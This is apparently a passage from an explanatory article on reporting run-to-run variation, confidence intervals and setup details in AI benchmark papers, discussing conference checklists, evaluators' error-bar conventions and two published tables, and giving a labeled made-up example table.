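In the pilot, μ_w is 11/107, or 0.103. The single-run variance p(1 − p) is 0.198, which leaves 0.095 for σ_b². A second run is worthwhile if a task costs more than about twice as much as an attempt, a third if it costs more than 5.5 times as much, and a tenth only if it costs more than 83 times as much. These thresholds are lower than for the coding problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, because the planning agent's results changed more from run to run.

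Li and colleagues built each task with its own data files, reference solution and checking program, and had people review it. Building such a task is probably far more expensive than running a model on it once, so it can make sense for them to do several runs. Most authors test models on benchmarks that someone else built. If a second suitable benchmark exists, they don't have to write its questions, and running it once will usually teach them more than repeating the first. Two or three runs on some of the questions are still useful for estimating run-to-run variation.

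### What the conference checklists require

The NeurIPS (2026) paper template includes a checklist, and the conference rejects papers without it. Item 7 covers error bars and statistical significance. Authors should define their bars and state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. They may use one-sigma bars (one standard deviation or standard error) if they label them. If they have not verified that errors are normal, they should preferably report a two-sigma bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. This is sensible advice for tables with few runs, where two standard errors give much lower coverage than 96%.

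A clearly labeled min–max range seems compatible with item 7, although the guidance doesn't mention such ranges. Authors can answer "no" if they justify it, for instance because error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), for the conference's benchmarks and datasets track, tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. The guidelines mention statistical soundness for papers on evaluation methods, and for new benchmarks they direct reviewers to the design of the tasks and the evaluation setup.

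Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the longer rules. He recalls that in 2021 the checklist had a single line about statistics, on whether authors reported error bars, for example over random seeds. He considers that question reasonable, because it is good to check whether a result is stable, but calls the later additions "statistics creep". The question in his title applies to any benchmark table, since the standard error over runs differs from the standard error over questions.

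The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organises the main conferences on language processing, has a separate checklist for its peer-review system, ACL Rolling Review. Papers should state whether each result is from a single run or is the average or maximum over several seeds, which would reveal when a table shows only the best runs. For error bars, the checklist suggests either repeating the experiment with different seeds or calculating Clopper–Pearson intervals. Repeating the experiment measures variation between runs, while Clopper–Pearson intervals measure uncertainty from the choice of questions, so one can't replace the other. Papers should also report the number of test examples, because a small difference may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. NeurIPS's checklist item on error bars doesn't cover the number of questions.

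Since EMNLP 2025, the ACL's conferences have published each accepted paper's checklist answers as an appendix, under a policy announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from that conference. They judged 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith because they were brief or empty. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answer to one of its subquestions. These figures cover all 23 questions, so the answers about error bars may be better or worse than the figures suggest.

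Jinnath and Zhao also describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers earn more "yes" answers. But authors who know about the pattern have a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt, so a reviewer should check the table itself.

A specific answer makes this easier. For item 7, *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* reports using 95% bootstrap intervals with 10,000 samples and calling a difference significant if its interval excludes zero. The answer would be better if it also included whether the bootstrap resampled tasks, model outputs or both.

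### What authors and evaluators report

Statistical tests are still rare. Arawjo cites a figure of 16% for the share of 445 benchmark papers that ran any. Among large evaluators, he found several conventions:

- Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system with standard errors.
- Epoch AI's interactive charts labelled their bars as standard errors, but only in two of the views.
- Scale AI printed a mean and a ± figure, which its full leaderboard called only a "range".
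- METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave clearly labelled 95% intervals but drew them very faintly.

Anthropic labeled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from this label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that Anthropic redrew answers to the same problems. If so, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

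Readers often lack details of the setup as well. Evaluation Cards, a public collection of benchmark results from the research group EvalEval, covers 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of its results, 78% lack at least one relevant setup detail. Output length is missing most often (77%), followed by decoding settings such as temperature (76%). Without the temperature, a reader can't tell whether a narrow range comes from a steady model or from settings that suppress variation.

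In a much smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 for how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. The sample is too small to measure the field as a whole, but missing costs are a practical problem for anyone deciding how many runs to make.

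Standard forms help only if they include the right fields. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page summary for each model, with the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score. The summary has no field for the number of runs or an interval. A developer could add these in a footnote, but most readers would still see only the score.

### Two published tables

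*ORAgentBench* is a good example of careful labelling. The caption of its main table states that DeepSeek V4 Pro's row averages three runs and every other row comes from one. A separate chart of the three runs uses standard deviations as error bars, which Li and colleagues call "descriptive estimates of run-to-run variability rather than confidence intervals" because there are only three runs.

The table has problems that the labels don't fix. Two of the three runs came from the same job, and the researchers chose the third because it was closest to the model's profile in the main table. Choosing a typical run tends to make the spread look smaller. The paper describes its main results as using skill files (written advice on solving such problems), but the three runs had none. The main table's pass rates for this model are exactly the averages of those three runs, so its row may not be comparable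 with the others. The table also marks the best and second-best agents, which solved 38 and 37 tasks in one run each. If their scores vary about as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, a lead of one task is no evidence that the first is better.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, print both an interval and a range. They built tools that read or change the internal activity of one language model, transferred them to other models, and measured how much of the effect of the other model's own tool each transferred tool recovered. On the question set TruthfulQA, one method recovered 77% on average, with a 95% interval of 69% to 85%. The averages for the five seeds ranged from 74% to 79%.

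The paper explains why the range and the interval differ. Each seed redrew both the prompts that defined the tools and the data used to fit the mapping between models, whereas the interval came from redrawing the models themselves. The result therefore depended little on the seed but could change considerably with a different set of models. A reader who saw only the range would think the 77% much more precise than it is.

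In another row, the range is more informative than the interval. When the researchers added only ten questions per dataset to the data for the mapping, recovery on the science test ARC averaged 43%, with an interval of 8% to 69%. The averages for single seeds ranged from 14% to 65%, so a team that ran one seed could have reported almost any figure in that range. Neither the interval nor the range reflects uncertainty from the choice of test questions, because every run used the same ones.

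### A model row and caption

The made-up table below uses models A and B from the earlier example. For a model with a single run, authors can print "n/a" in the range column, as Khan and Misri do, so that nobody mistakes a missing range for a score that didn't vary. If a table has room for only one measure of uncertainty and the text ranks the models, the interval for the gap between them is the one to keep.

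| Model | Runs | Mean (%) | Lowest–highest run (%) | 95% interval for new questions (%) | Gap to A, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 71.2 | 69.7–72.7 | 64.5–77.1 | – |
| B | 3 | 73.2 | 71.7–74.7 | 66.7–78.9 | +2.0 (−2.9 to +6.9) |

> The table shows accuracy on 198 multiple-choice questions. We ran each model three times on every question and discarded no runs. Each run used a new random seed for sampling at temperature 1.0, with the same model version, prompt, provider and scoring code. The lowest and highest scores describe these three runs and are not a confidence interval. The intervals for new questions are 95% Wilson intervals with n = 198, which treat the questions as a random sample of similar ones. They are slightly too wide because they don't account for averaging over three runs. The 95% paired interval for the gap is based on the difference between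 the two models' three-run averages on each question. The supplement contains the result of every question in every run.
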